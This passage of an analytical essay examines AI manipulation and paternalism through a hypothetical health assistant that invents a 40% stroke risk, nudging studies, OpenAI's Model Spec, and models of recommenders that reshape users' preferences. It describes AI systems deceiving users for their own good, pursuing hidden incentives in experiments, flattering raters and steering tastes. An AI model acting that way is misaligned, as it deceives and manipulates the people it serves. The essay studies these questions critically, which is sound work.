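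In the PUPPET taxonomy from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) first ask whether an influence is manipulation and then, as a separate question, whether it is wrong. The first answer depends on how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and how far the system tailors it to the individual. The second depends on whose benefit the influence serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the resulting action, and how much more power the influencer has. Like Cohen, they don't require every feature to be present.

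This let them study manipulation with good aims as well as bad ones. They randomly assigned 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to six conditions and had each person discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o. In two conditions, the model had no hidden incentive. In the other four, they gave it manipulative tactics and a hidden incentive, harmful in two and prosocial in two. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful incentive might be to make the person dependent on the chatbot, and a prosocial one to offer real support. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

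Shen and colleagues also applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to these conversations. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A label for manipulative tactics may therefore predict a conversation's effect poorly, whether or not the label implies that the tactics are wrong.

The separation isn't complete. Shen and colleagues describe manipulation as undermining autonomy, which already counts against it. Their first question therefore belongs to the middle option. They also acknowledge that an influence can be good for society but paternalistic towards the individual. Such an influence doesn't fit a simple division into harmful and prosocial incentives.

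Even so, separating the questions helps when people label data. Suppose ten raters read the conversation in (b). All of them see that the assistant quoted a false figure to frighten the man, but six think this is justified because the drug may prevent a stroke. If the instructions define manipulation as wrongful influence, those six will answer "no" and the other four "yes". Only 21 of the 45 pairs of raters then agree, which looks like carelessness or bad instructions. More training won't help, because the raters understand the conversation and disagree about when it is acceptable to mislead people. If the researchers settle the label by majority vote, they will record that no manipulation took place.

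If the researchers instead ask whether the assistant used a false figure to frighten the man, all ten raters can say yes. The researchers can then ask separately whether this was acceptable, and the six-to-four split will show up as a disagreement about values.

If the label "manipulation" is only descriptive, a developer still has to decide what to prevent. A filter for frightening falsehoods would catch the supplement seller in (c), but might also catch a villain's speech in a story the user asked for. The developer can block the first and allow the second without much argument, but it is harder to decide what to do about (b), where the assistant misleads the man for his own good.

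## Manipulation for the target's own good

The views differ most sharply on version (b), where the health assistant tells a man that his ten-year risk of a stroke is 40%. His risk is really 10%, and the drug he then takes cuts it to 7%. This isn't manipulation under the interest condition, because he benefits, but it is under the autonomy condition and most views that require neither kind of harm, because of how the assistant persuaded him.

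If (b) is manipulation, the developer has to show that the benefit outweighs a pro tanto wrong. If it isn't, critics can still object to it as paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, an act is paternalistic when people would prefer not to be treated that way and its only justification is that it makes them better off. One example is a husband hiding the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Version (b) fits this description if the man would object to being misled and the developer's only justification is the users' health.

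The case for (b) looks weaker if we compare it with honest advice instead of no advice. Suppose 60 men in 100 would take the drug after hearing the true figures, and 85 would take it after hearing the false one. The 60 would have taken the drug anyway, so the false figure can help only the other 25, whose risk falls by three percentage points each. The assistant therefore misleads 100 men to prevent, on average, less than one stroke over ten years.

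Those 25 are also the men who would have turned the drug down if they had known the truth. Some of them may dislike taking pills every day and think a three-point reduction isn't worth it. Others may put off anything to do with doctors and regret it later. Both groups take the drug because of the false figure, but it is much easier to argue that the false figure helps the second group.

### Better off as judged by themselves

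Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) is the best-known defence of steering people for their own good. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any options or changing their cost much. Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is about people's interests, but it leaves them to decide what those interests are.

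The standard works best for people who want something but don't get round to it. If an employee has meant for years to start saving for retirement, an employer who enrols her by default and lets her opt out helps her do what she already wanted. But some employees have no opinion for the employer to respect. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that people may stay in a default plan only because they never look at the paperwork. They are free to leave, but first they have to spend time finding out that they have a choice.

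Sunstein argues in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges don't insult human agency, because one of their main points is to preserve freedom of choice. This is a good answer to the charge of coercion but a weak one to the charge of manipulation, since manipulation usually leaves people's options open too, as it did for the man in (b), who was free to refuse the drug.

Nudges that only give people information or make it easier to understand seem the least manipulative, but someone still has to select the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for their health and think less about taste. Defaults, framing and the order of options are harder cases, because they often work through habits of thought that people don't notice. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms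 make a nudge manipulative.

T. M. Wilkinson argues that a decision process is perverted when it depends on factors the person would normally consider irrelevant. By this test, a cafeteria manipulates customers who choose salad because it is at eye level, unless they think that is a good reason to eat it. Defaults are less clear, because people can treat them as recommendations. One new employee may keep the default pension because she assumes her employer picked a sensible plan, which is at least some reason to keep it. Another may keep it because she didn't notice the opt-out box. The same form may therefore interfere with the second employee's reasoning but not the first's.

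The health assistant could also steer the man without saying anything false. It could tell him that the drug cuts his risk of a stroke by 30%, or that it prevents a stroke in three of every 100 men. Both are true, since three is 30% of the ten who would otherwise have one, but the first sounds much more impressive. If the assistant gives only the first because more users then take the drug, the man may overestimate the benefit almost as badly as in (b). Under the interest condition, the answer is the same as in (b), because he benefits from the drug. Under the autonomy condition, it depends on whether he understands how small his risk was without the drug.

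### Whether framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often reply that the assistant has to present the figures in some way. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. They argue that if every presentation pushes people in some direction, choosing the most helpful one can't be manipulation.

The fact that people will always be subject to some non-rational influence doesn't by itself justify using it on them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car and can't avoid bumping into people. When he sees a rival for the job standing by the door, Jones deliberately bumps him out of the car just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Renzo makes a similar argument.

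The case of Jones's bump shows that a deliberate frame need not be innocent just because some frame was unavoidable. It doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong, because the bump was also spiteful and deprived his rival of the interview. If Jones had instead nudged a dozing stranger whose stop was coming up, few people would object, although that bump would have been just as deliberate. The purpose and effect of a push also matter, and the helpful nudge differs from Jones's bump in both.

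The train and the cafeteria also differ because Jones could have tried not to bump anyone, whereas the cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere. But the manager doesn't have to choose the arrangement for its effect on customers. He could arrange the dishes alphabetically or change the order every day. Similarly, the surgeon can say that of 100 patients 90 survive and ten die, and the assistant can give both the 30% and the three in 100. These presentations may still influence people slightly, but nobody has chosen them for that effect.

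Koralus makes a related objection to Sunstein, who has written that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable". Choice architecture means the setting in which people choose, and Sunstein uses the term so broadly that it includes a sunny day or a full moon. Koralus compares this to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout "planning" stretches the word. Koralus also points out that many choices come out much the same regardless of wording. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference, and some of these effects shrink with experience.

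Defaults are harder to avoid. An employer can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose before continuing. Making everyone choose avoids the default but takes up their time, and nobody could cope with a form for every small decision, as Koralus accepts. Employers and software developers therefore have to set some defaults, and it is reasonable to choose the ones most people would want.

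The argument from inevitability does not justify (b), because although the assistant had to describe the man's risk somehow, it didn't have to state it as four times what it was. Sunstein would presumably agree, since he says that public officials should avoid manipulation and owe citizens transparency even when their aims are legitimate.

### What happens to people when someone nudges them

If nudges harm autonomy or welfare, one might expect people to feel it. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) tested what happens when people are nudged after refusing consent. They explained to 1,518 UK citizens what a nudge is, using examples such as opt-out organ donation, and asked whether they consented to being nudged; 1,081 (71%) agreed and 437 (29%) refused. Everyone could then give from £0 to £10 of extra survey winnings to a charity of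 their choice, with £2 marked as the default.

The people who had agreed gave £4.50 on average, and those who had refused gave £4.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of each group stayed with the default. The researchers then told participants that they had been nudged, with or without their consent, and let them change their donations. Only 6% of those who had agreed and 7% of those who had refused wanted to.

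After this disclosure, Gerver and colleagues measured welfare by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, their happiness, their resentment and approval of the nudge, and their regret about the donation. Those who had refused were about 1.6 points less happy and 1.3 points more resentful, and their approval was about 0.9 points lower. They also reported slightly more regret, but that difference was not reliable once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

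This design can't establish the title's claim that nudging against consent lowers welfare. People chose whether to consent, and those who refused were less trusting on average and leaned further to the right. They might have been less happy after any request for money. Most of the differences remained after statistical controls and matching similar participants, but these methods can't rule this out. A better test would nudge a random half of the people who refused and leave the other half alone.

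The experiment also had no group without a default, so it can't show that the default raised donations at all. With average gifts above £4, a suggested £2 may even have lowered them. Participants gave their ratings just after learning that the researchers had ignored their refusal, so the ratings probably reflect annoyance about that more than any effect of the default itself. That annoyance is still a drawback, though it would not have arisen if nobody had told them, and an AI developer whose users discovered something similar would probably face it too.

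In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, the Utrecht researchers Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020) asked more directly about autonomy. They had 455 people imagine moving into a flat and choosing from 14 "green" amenities, each adding a few dollars to the rent. One group saw a form with every amenity already ticked, another read a plea to think of the environment and select as many as possible, and a third saw a plain list. After reading an explanation of the technique, participants rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" from 1 to 5.

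People expected to feel less autonomous with the ticked boxes (3.36 on average) than with the plain list (3.89). The plea also scored 3.89, although participants said it put more pressure on them than the plain list did. They seem to have minded the hidden influence more than the open pressure. In a later experiment in the same paper, the effect was smaller when the explanation did not mention that people are usually unaware of such nudges.

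Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, then compared these expectations with what people feel when actually nudged. They asked participants in an online survey to do a longer version that would take five more minutes for no extra pay. Some only imagined the request, while others had to answer it. The scores from the imagined choices in both papers were as follows.

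| Imagined choice | Plain form | Default | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green amenities, nudge explained (2020) | 3.89 | 3.36 | Yes |
| Longer survey, nudge explained (2021, first study) | 3.96 | 3.80 | No |
| Longer survey, nudge not explained (2021, third study) | 3.90 | 3.78 | No |
| Longer survey, nudge explained (2021, third study) | 3.90 | 3.69 | Yes |

The difference disappeared when people made the choice for real. In the second study, with 454 participants, 61% chose the longer survey when it was preselected and 45% when nothing was, but both groups felt about equally autonomous. The third study, with 1,322 participants across its real and imagined versions, again found no effect on felt autonomy, even when the form explained the nudge. That result is harder to interpret because this time the default didn't reliably change what people chose.

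Wachner and colleagues call this good news for nudges. But the finding is about how people feel, and people can feel autonomous without being so, as the same researchers had noted in their 2020 paper. A hidden influence that worked perfectly would leave people feeling as free as before. In the second study, about 16 in every 100 people apparently gave up five minutes because of a mark in a box. They may well have believed the choice was entirely their own, and the man in (b) would probably say the same about the drug.

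The study could also have missed a real drop in felt autonomy. Suppose the 16 people the default swayed each felt half a point less autonomous, and nobody else was affected. The group's average would fall by only 0.08 points, too little to detect reliably with about 150 people in each group. Also, only five minutes of their time was at stake, and people might react differently to a nudge about surgery or their savings.

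### When an AI system does the nudging

Unlike a cafeteria display, which is the same for every customer, an AI system can choose different words for each user and keep adjusting them. This could improve nudges. According to Koralus, research found that warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with self-control problems, whom they are most meant to help, and more effect on other people, who dislike the labels. Sunstein has suggested that AI could solve such problems by personalizing nudges, which would let it leave the second group alone.

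Koralus objects that personalization makes nudges harder to hold to account. If everyone sees the same warning label, people can compare notes and complain about it. If an assistant stresses family to one user, money to another and fear of hospitals to a third, none of them knows what the others saw. At most they might share a general notice that the assistant may nudge them in the public interest, which Koralus thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner. Koralus is arguing about what could happen and offers no measurements. Outside auditors with access to enough conversations could make some of the comparisons that users can't.

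Repetition also matters, because an assistant can raise the same subject whenever its user seems receptive, whereas a customer walks past the salad only once a day. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that slight, persistent influences may be more dangerous than open attacks because they build up unnoticed. A year of small remarks about health, each as easy to dismiss as a single reminder to take a pill, could change how a person thinks about every meal.

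Small effects matter at scale. If a phrase persuades one more user in 1,000 to start a drug, no individual user is likely to complain, but with 50 million users, that is 50,000 people taking a drug they would otherwise have refused. A mistake about who benefits from the drug would reach all of them at once, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

The operator's interests may also differ from the user's. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that urges someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. They compare it with an agent that says the same thing mainly because an insurer requires its customers to meet activity targets. They think the first may support the person's interests, while the second may be exploitative manipulation.

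If the user needed to stand up anyway, the interest condition doesn't separate the two cases, because both agents give the same advice and both users benefit. The autonomy condition can separate them if the second user believes the reminder is about their health, because they are then relying on a medical judgement nobody made. On Klenk's account, the second agent may be manipulative simply because it would have sent the reminder whether or not the user had any reason to stand.

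The difference affects what the agent does when the user's health and the insurer's targets conflict. Suppose the user has sprained an ankle and should rest. An agent that follows vital signs and medical advice should stop the reminders, whereas one that follows the insurer's targets will continue until the user has stood up often enough. A developer could test which aim an agent follows by giving it cases where the two conflict, since in other cases an agent that serves the insurer could look just like one that serves the user.

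Many operators have milder conflicts of interest than this. Jenkins and colleagues mention advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, who can all shape what an agent does through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. They can do so without intending harm. A pharmacy chain that pays for a health assistant may sincerely want its customers to be well and still prefer that they get well by buying its products.

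### OpenAI's written rules

Developers have begun to write down what their models may do to influence people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that the company won't allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The sentence lists manipulation and loss of autonomy separately and makes no exception for uses that benefit people. An operator who deployed (b) to millions of users would have trouble defending it under this rule by pointing to the strokes it prevented.

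OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarizes an earlier version of the spec, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions". It describes a balance between avoiding "steering users with an agenda" and working to understand users' goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. An assistant that followed this advice could tell the man in (b) that he seems to be taking his blood pressure too lightly, but it could not invent a figure to make him agree.

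The meaning of "agenda" is less clear. Getting users to take a useful drug is an agenda in the ordinary sense, even if the developer has no other motive. If the rule covers agendas of this kind, the assistant should give the man both the 30% and the three in 100 and let him decide. If it covers only hidden or self-serving aims, the assistant could choose the more persuasive figure for his sake. The phrase about people's own decisions supports the stricter reading.

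OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update mainly concerned relationships with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how clearly models describe their own limits.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers should aim for AI systems that not only avoid harm but also help people flourish. They acknowledge that this could turn into paternalism if a system has hidden values, pushes users towards them and calls the result benevolent. In response, they distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to help them live up to their own long-term goals, from guidance towards goals that somebody else sets for them. Users could then choose between an assistant that just follows instructions and one that challenges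 them.

### Consent, disclosure and later approval

Asking people in advance is the most promising way to make such influence legitimate. If the man tells his assistant that he always puts off decisions about his health and wants it to push him, pushing him is no longer paternalistic in the encyclopedia's sense, because he doesn't object. Gerver and colleagues argue that people who consent waive their right not to be manipulated. They add that this can work even when people don't know about each nudge, as long as they understand in general what nudges are. In their figures, 71% said yes, which suggests that asking needn't exclude most people.

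But the man has agreed only to what he had in mind. He probably meant reminders, and perhaps a blunt description of what a stroke is like. He is unlikely to have meant false figures. If he did agree to those, he would have reason to doubt every figure the assistant gave him, including the true ones. Consent therefore works better for pressure and defaults than for deception.

How the developer asks also matters. A pre-ticked box that says "help me make healthier choices" would use a nudge to get consent to nudging. Jenkins and colleagues think one-off consent suits AI agents badly, because a single request can set off many actions and the same permission may mean something different later. Asking every time doesn't work either, since people get used to clicking "yes", as they have with cookie banners. They mention that an agent could instead learn what its user wants and ask only before doing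 something unexpected. An agent that had permission to remind the man about his pills would then have to ask again before it started commenting on his drinking. How unexpected an action must be before the agent asks is still an open question.

Disclosure requires less of users. An employer can tell staff that it has enrolled them because most people want a pension, and the default may still work. Several experiments have found that openly explained nudges work as well as unexplained ones, but the explained default in Wachner and colleagues' 2021 paper had no reliable effect. If the assistant in (b) told the man that it had quadrupled the risk figure to get him to take the drug, he would stop believing the figure. If an influence would stop working once the target understood it, that is a strong sign that it depends on a mistake.

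Influence can be manipulative even when it is disclosed, since a guilt trip can work in full view. Gerver and colleagues make a similar point about defaults. Someone who knows that a charity has suggested a sum may still feel pressured to give more than they can afford. Disclosure is more useful against conflicts of interest. If the agent tells the user that its reminder to stand up comes from an insurer's activity target, the user can ignore it when their ankle hurts.

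Approval after the event is the weakest of these safeguards. It comes too late to protect anyone who objects, and Gerver and colleagues note that many people may object even when most approve. The influence may also have produced the approval. In (b), a man who still believes that his risk was 40% will naturally be grateful to the assistant, so the developer would learn nothing by asking him before he knew the true figure. Even then, he couldn't know whether the drug had saved him from a stroke. He could say only whether he would have wanted the assistant to frighten him for a three-point reduction in risk, and the developer could have asked him that beforehand.

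## Judging harm when the influence changes what the target wants

In most cases so far, the target wanted much the same things before and after the influence. The man in version (b) wanted to avoid a stroke all along, so we could ask whether the assistant had helped him avoid one. But influence can also change what people want. The interest condition then becomes unstable, because we usually use people's preferences to judge whether they are worse off, and the influencer has changed those preferences.

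Suppose a user values an hour of serious reading at 8 and an hour of gossip at 2. A recommender, the software that chooses what appears in the user's feed, shows gossip until the user values reading at 3 and gossip at 7. The user now spends the hour on gossip. This is a loss by the user's original values but not by the new ones.

| Values used | Gossip | Reading | Result of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
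| The user's old values | 2 | 8 | Loss of 6 |
| The user's new values | 7 | 3 | Gain of 4 |
| Each self's own values | 7 (now) | 8 (before) | Loss of 1 |

The recommender did the same thing in every row. Under the interest condition, it may have manipulated the user if we judge harm by the user's old values, but not if we judge it by the new ones.

The last row assumes that the user's 7 today and 8 last year are on the same scale, which is hard to check. Oddly, this comparison also makes a recommender less likely to count as manipulative the more thoroughly it changes the user's tastes. If the user had come to value gossip at 9 instead of 7, the row would show a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1.

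### Earlier and later preferences

If we judge harm by the user's earlier preferences, the recommender can't improve its own assessment by changing the user, but we also have to count good education as harm. Suppose a student values an hour of reading at 3 and an hour of gossip at 7, and a teacher gets her to value them at 8 and 2. By her earlier preferences, each hour she now spends reading instead of gossiping is a loss of 4, yet few people would say the teacher harmed her. Carroll and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about treating any significant change from a person's initial state as harmful. People change even when nobody manipulates them, and many of the changes are good.

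One reason to judge harm by the person's later preferences is that those are the preferences the person now has. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings get him to stop, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. It would be strange to say he is worse off because he used to enjoy those calls.

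However, if only later preferences count, an influencer can justify almost anything by making people like it. Sunstein quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero "loved Big Brother". In another of his examples, Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she comes to prefer it. If her default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have come to prefer that one. Either default meets Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't determine which default to choose. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

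The problem is worse for decisions that change a person's whole outlook, such as having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard is indeterminate in these cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think comparing people's welfare may settle some cases, though it is unclear whether such different lives can be compared.

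Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains why satisfaction can be poor evidence that someone is doing well. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because people come, without noticing, to want what they can get. He distinguishes this from learning by experience and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the old options return. If the recommender put serious articles back at the top of the feed and the user soon valued them at 8 again, the taste for gossip was probably adaptive. If the user had plenty of both and still preferred gossip, the preference would look more like learning. But a strong habit might also persist, so this test can miss the cases where the recommender has changed the user most. Elster's distinction gives us a reason to distrust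 some later preferences, but it doesn't provide another standard for judging harm.

### Giving weight to both selves

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) shows that people's approval both before and after an influence isn't enough to make it unobjectionable. In the paper's example, someone without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting a child, they would value life as a parent at only 12 and life without children at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so they would approve of a nudge towards it at both times. But the nudge takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

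Pettigrew's solution is to let each person's present self decide on behalf of all their selves. A self's local utility for a life is the value that self gives it. The person should decide by global utility, a weighted average of the local utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter. Parenthood then has a global utility of ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is not legitimate.

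The calculation can also favour a nudge the person doesn't currently want. In a second example, someone values staying child-free at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt, provided their global utilities favour it afterwards too.

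If we treat reading and gossip as two ways of life, switching to gossip scores ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 7 = 3.25, and continuing to read scores 8. No other weights would change the verdict, because neither self values gossip as highly as 8. But suppose the recommender made the user so fanatical that they valued gossip at 30. Gossip would then score 9 before the change, and even higher afterwards if the user still gave most weight to their present self. Pettigrew's test therefore rules out the recommender in the original example but allows one that creates a strong enough passion for gossip.

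Pettigrew lets people give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, but a love of gossip is hardly abhorrent. They can also give little weight to a future self they don't identify with, which would make the influence harder to justify. However, most people have never thought about how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew says that anyone who wants to nudge such people needs strong evidence of the weights they would choose, and that this evidence is hard to get. A company whose recommender infers people's tastes from their clicks is unlikely to have it.

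### Preferences the person would have had anyway

We could also judge the change by the preferences the user would have developed without the recommender. Suppose the user was already tiring of serious reading and would have come to value it at 6 and gossip at 4. The switch is then a loss of 2 instead of 6. This way, we don't blame the recommender for changes that would have happened anyway.

But what would have happened anyway isn't necessarily good. If a teenager's friends were about to draw him into an extremist group, an assistant that made him lose interest would count as changing him for the worse by this standard. The standard also requires us to specify what the user would have seen instead. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise an earlier proposal that treated changes as natural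 if random recommendations would also have produced them. Some users also welcome the changes a recommender causes, as they point out, so we can't tell whether a user wanted a change just by knowing what caused it.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys gossip but wishes they didn't has what they call a guilty pleasure. If our user feels this way, we can call the new taste a harm without claiming that reading is better than gossip. If the user always felt too serious and is glad to have a lighter hobby, the change benefited them.

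Such conflicts seem to be common. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had a self-control issue, such as eating too much or saving too little.

Ashton and Franklin distinguish a guilty pleasure from a wish to have different tastes in future, since people don't always want to give up their guilty pleasures. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender would harm people if it changed their tastes against such wishes, or if it kept them from losing tastes they wanted to lose.

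People can also have preferences about how their tastes change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. For example, a person might be happy to come to love jazz through a friend's records but object if a music service had encouraged the taste because jazz was cheap to license. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions or wanted AI to be neutral. However, people who object to AI that argues for a position may not object to a feed that changes their tastes without arguing for anything.

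Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change meta-preferences too, which is the main problem with relying on them. The feed might mix gossip with jokes about pretentious people who read serious books, until the user no longer wished to be one of them and stopped feeling guilty about enjoying the gossip. Asking whether the user wanted this second change only raises the same problem about a higher-level preference. Critics make a similar objection to Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

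Meta-preferences may still be more reliable in practice because they change more slowly. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences over several years. Ashton and Franklin say this needs research.

### Objective goods

Some economists would judge harm by the preferences people would have if they made no errors in their thinking. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman objects that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, as behavioural economists have found. Removing a person's errors may therefore not reveal a settled preference between reading and gossip.

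On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whatever they want. If knowledge is one of them, and the user learns less from gossip, the user has lost something. The charge of elitism applies here too, since the people who write such lists tend to like serious reading.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes a less demanding approach. It argues that satisfying a preference an AI system has induced is not the same as flourishing, which it associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It draws on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

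On this view, an hour of gossip isn't necessarily a loss. The user is worse off if months of short posts have left them unable to concentrate on a long article, but not if they can still read one and would rather not. This makes the approach less elitist, though we still have to decide which abilities matter, since many people have lost the ability to read a paper map and don't seem much worse off.

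### A model in which the goal can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model for training AI systems. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with some probability. A reward function *R(s, a, s′)* scores the step. Training aims to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

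In their version, the person also has a cognitive state *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. An action can change both the world and the person, so the probability of reaching the next pair (*s′*, *θ′*) depends on *s*, *θ* and *a*. The same step can score differently under different reward functions. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

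In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores them at 100. Suppose we score each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30, while showing him the theories each time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system trained to maximise this total would turn Bob into a believer, although he didn't want that beforehand.

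Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different way to choose which preferences the system should serve. Changing one number in the reading example shows how they differ. Suppose the user would have kept reading if left alone, but a single hour of gossip permanently lowers the value they place on reading from 8 to 3 and raises the value they place on gossip from 2 to 9.

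| Notion | Preferences that count | Would the system show gossip? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's in each hour | Yes, over eight hours or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Yes, even for one hour | Ignores what people wanted before |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | No | Can lock in early preferences |
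| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had anyway | No | No credit for improving on these |
| Constrained real-time | The user's in each hour, with no influence on them allowed | No | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one hour ahead | No | Misses later costs |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Designer must decide what is right |
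| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | No | Often allows only inaction |

The first row shows why a system that plans further ahead can score higher by influencing the person. Over eight hours, gossip scores 2 + 7 × 9 = 65, and reading scores 8 × 8 = 64. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

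Planning over a shorter horizon also has risks. Clickbait gets more attention now but reduces users' trust in the recommendations later, and a myopic system doesn't account for that loss.

Using initial preferences would protect our reader, but it would keep someone who started as a gossip fan from ever moving on to other interests. It also doesn't guarantee that the system won't change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Using natural shifts can lead to the same result if Derek would have kept the ambition when left alone.

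Under ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, the system may do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must use one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. But Bob the believer and Bob the sceptic disagree so strongly that only inaction passes. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might also have to do very little, since some version of a student or patient would object to almost any change.

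Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training approximates some of these notions. Training a recommender on clicks resembles real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, and the chatbot may learn to flatter users because flattery can raise the ratings. A developer can therefore end up rewarding influence on preferences without deciding to.

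The model also shows that the scores alone don't determine which influence is good. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has the energy, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both.

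One could reply that the model leaves out relevant differences between the two cases, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. That seems right, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could find and include every relevant fact in a realistic system. The reply also implies that preferences aren't enough, so anyone who uses the interest condition in cases like these needs some other reason to say that Bob ends up worse off and Diana doesn't.

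### Limits on influence instead of a single standard

Some later work focuses less on choosing one set of preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that developers should find out why people's moral judgements change before deciding which judgements an AI system should follow. People might change their judgements because they thought more carefully, or because they considered less of the available information. If a user changed their mind after thinking harder, the system should probably follow the later judgement.

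In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. They think AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to basic values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within limits on how it may change them.

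One limit, inner coherence, restricts how much conflict the system may create between the layers, as when a user wants gossip but still thinks of themselves as a serious reader. Another limit, reflective endorsement, restricts how much the person may regret the whole course of events, looking back at the end.

Many bad recommenders are bad because they break these limits, but a thorough enough one could stay within both. It could remove the conflict by changing how the user thinks of themselves, so that the user looks back without regret. Kanwal and Tran also want limits that protect people's beliefs and guard against manipulation, and these would have to rule out such a recommender. Someone must still decide how much influence is too much, and they can't decide it by whether the user approves in the end.

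### Whether the autonomy condition avoids the problem

Defenders of the autonomy condition can ask how the user came to prefer gossip, without deciding whether valuing gossip at 7 is worse than valuing reading at 8. If a friend had argued that gossip helps people understand each other, and the user had thought it over and agreed, the user would have stayed in control. The recommender gave no reasons and showed gossip until the user's tastes changed. That counts against the recommender whichever values we use to measure the loss.

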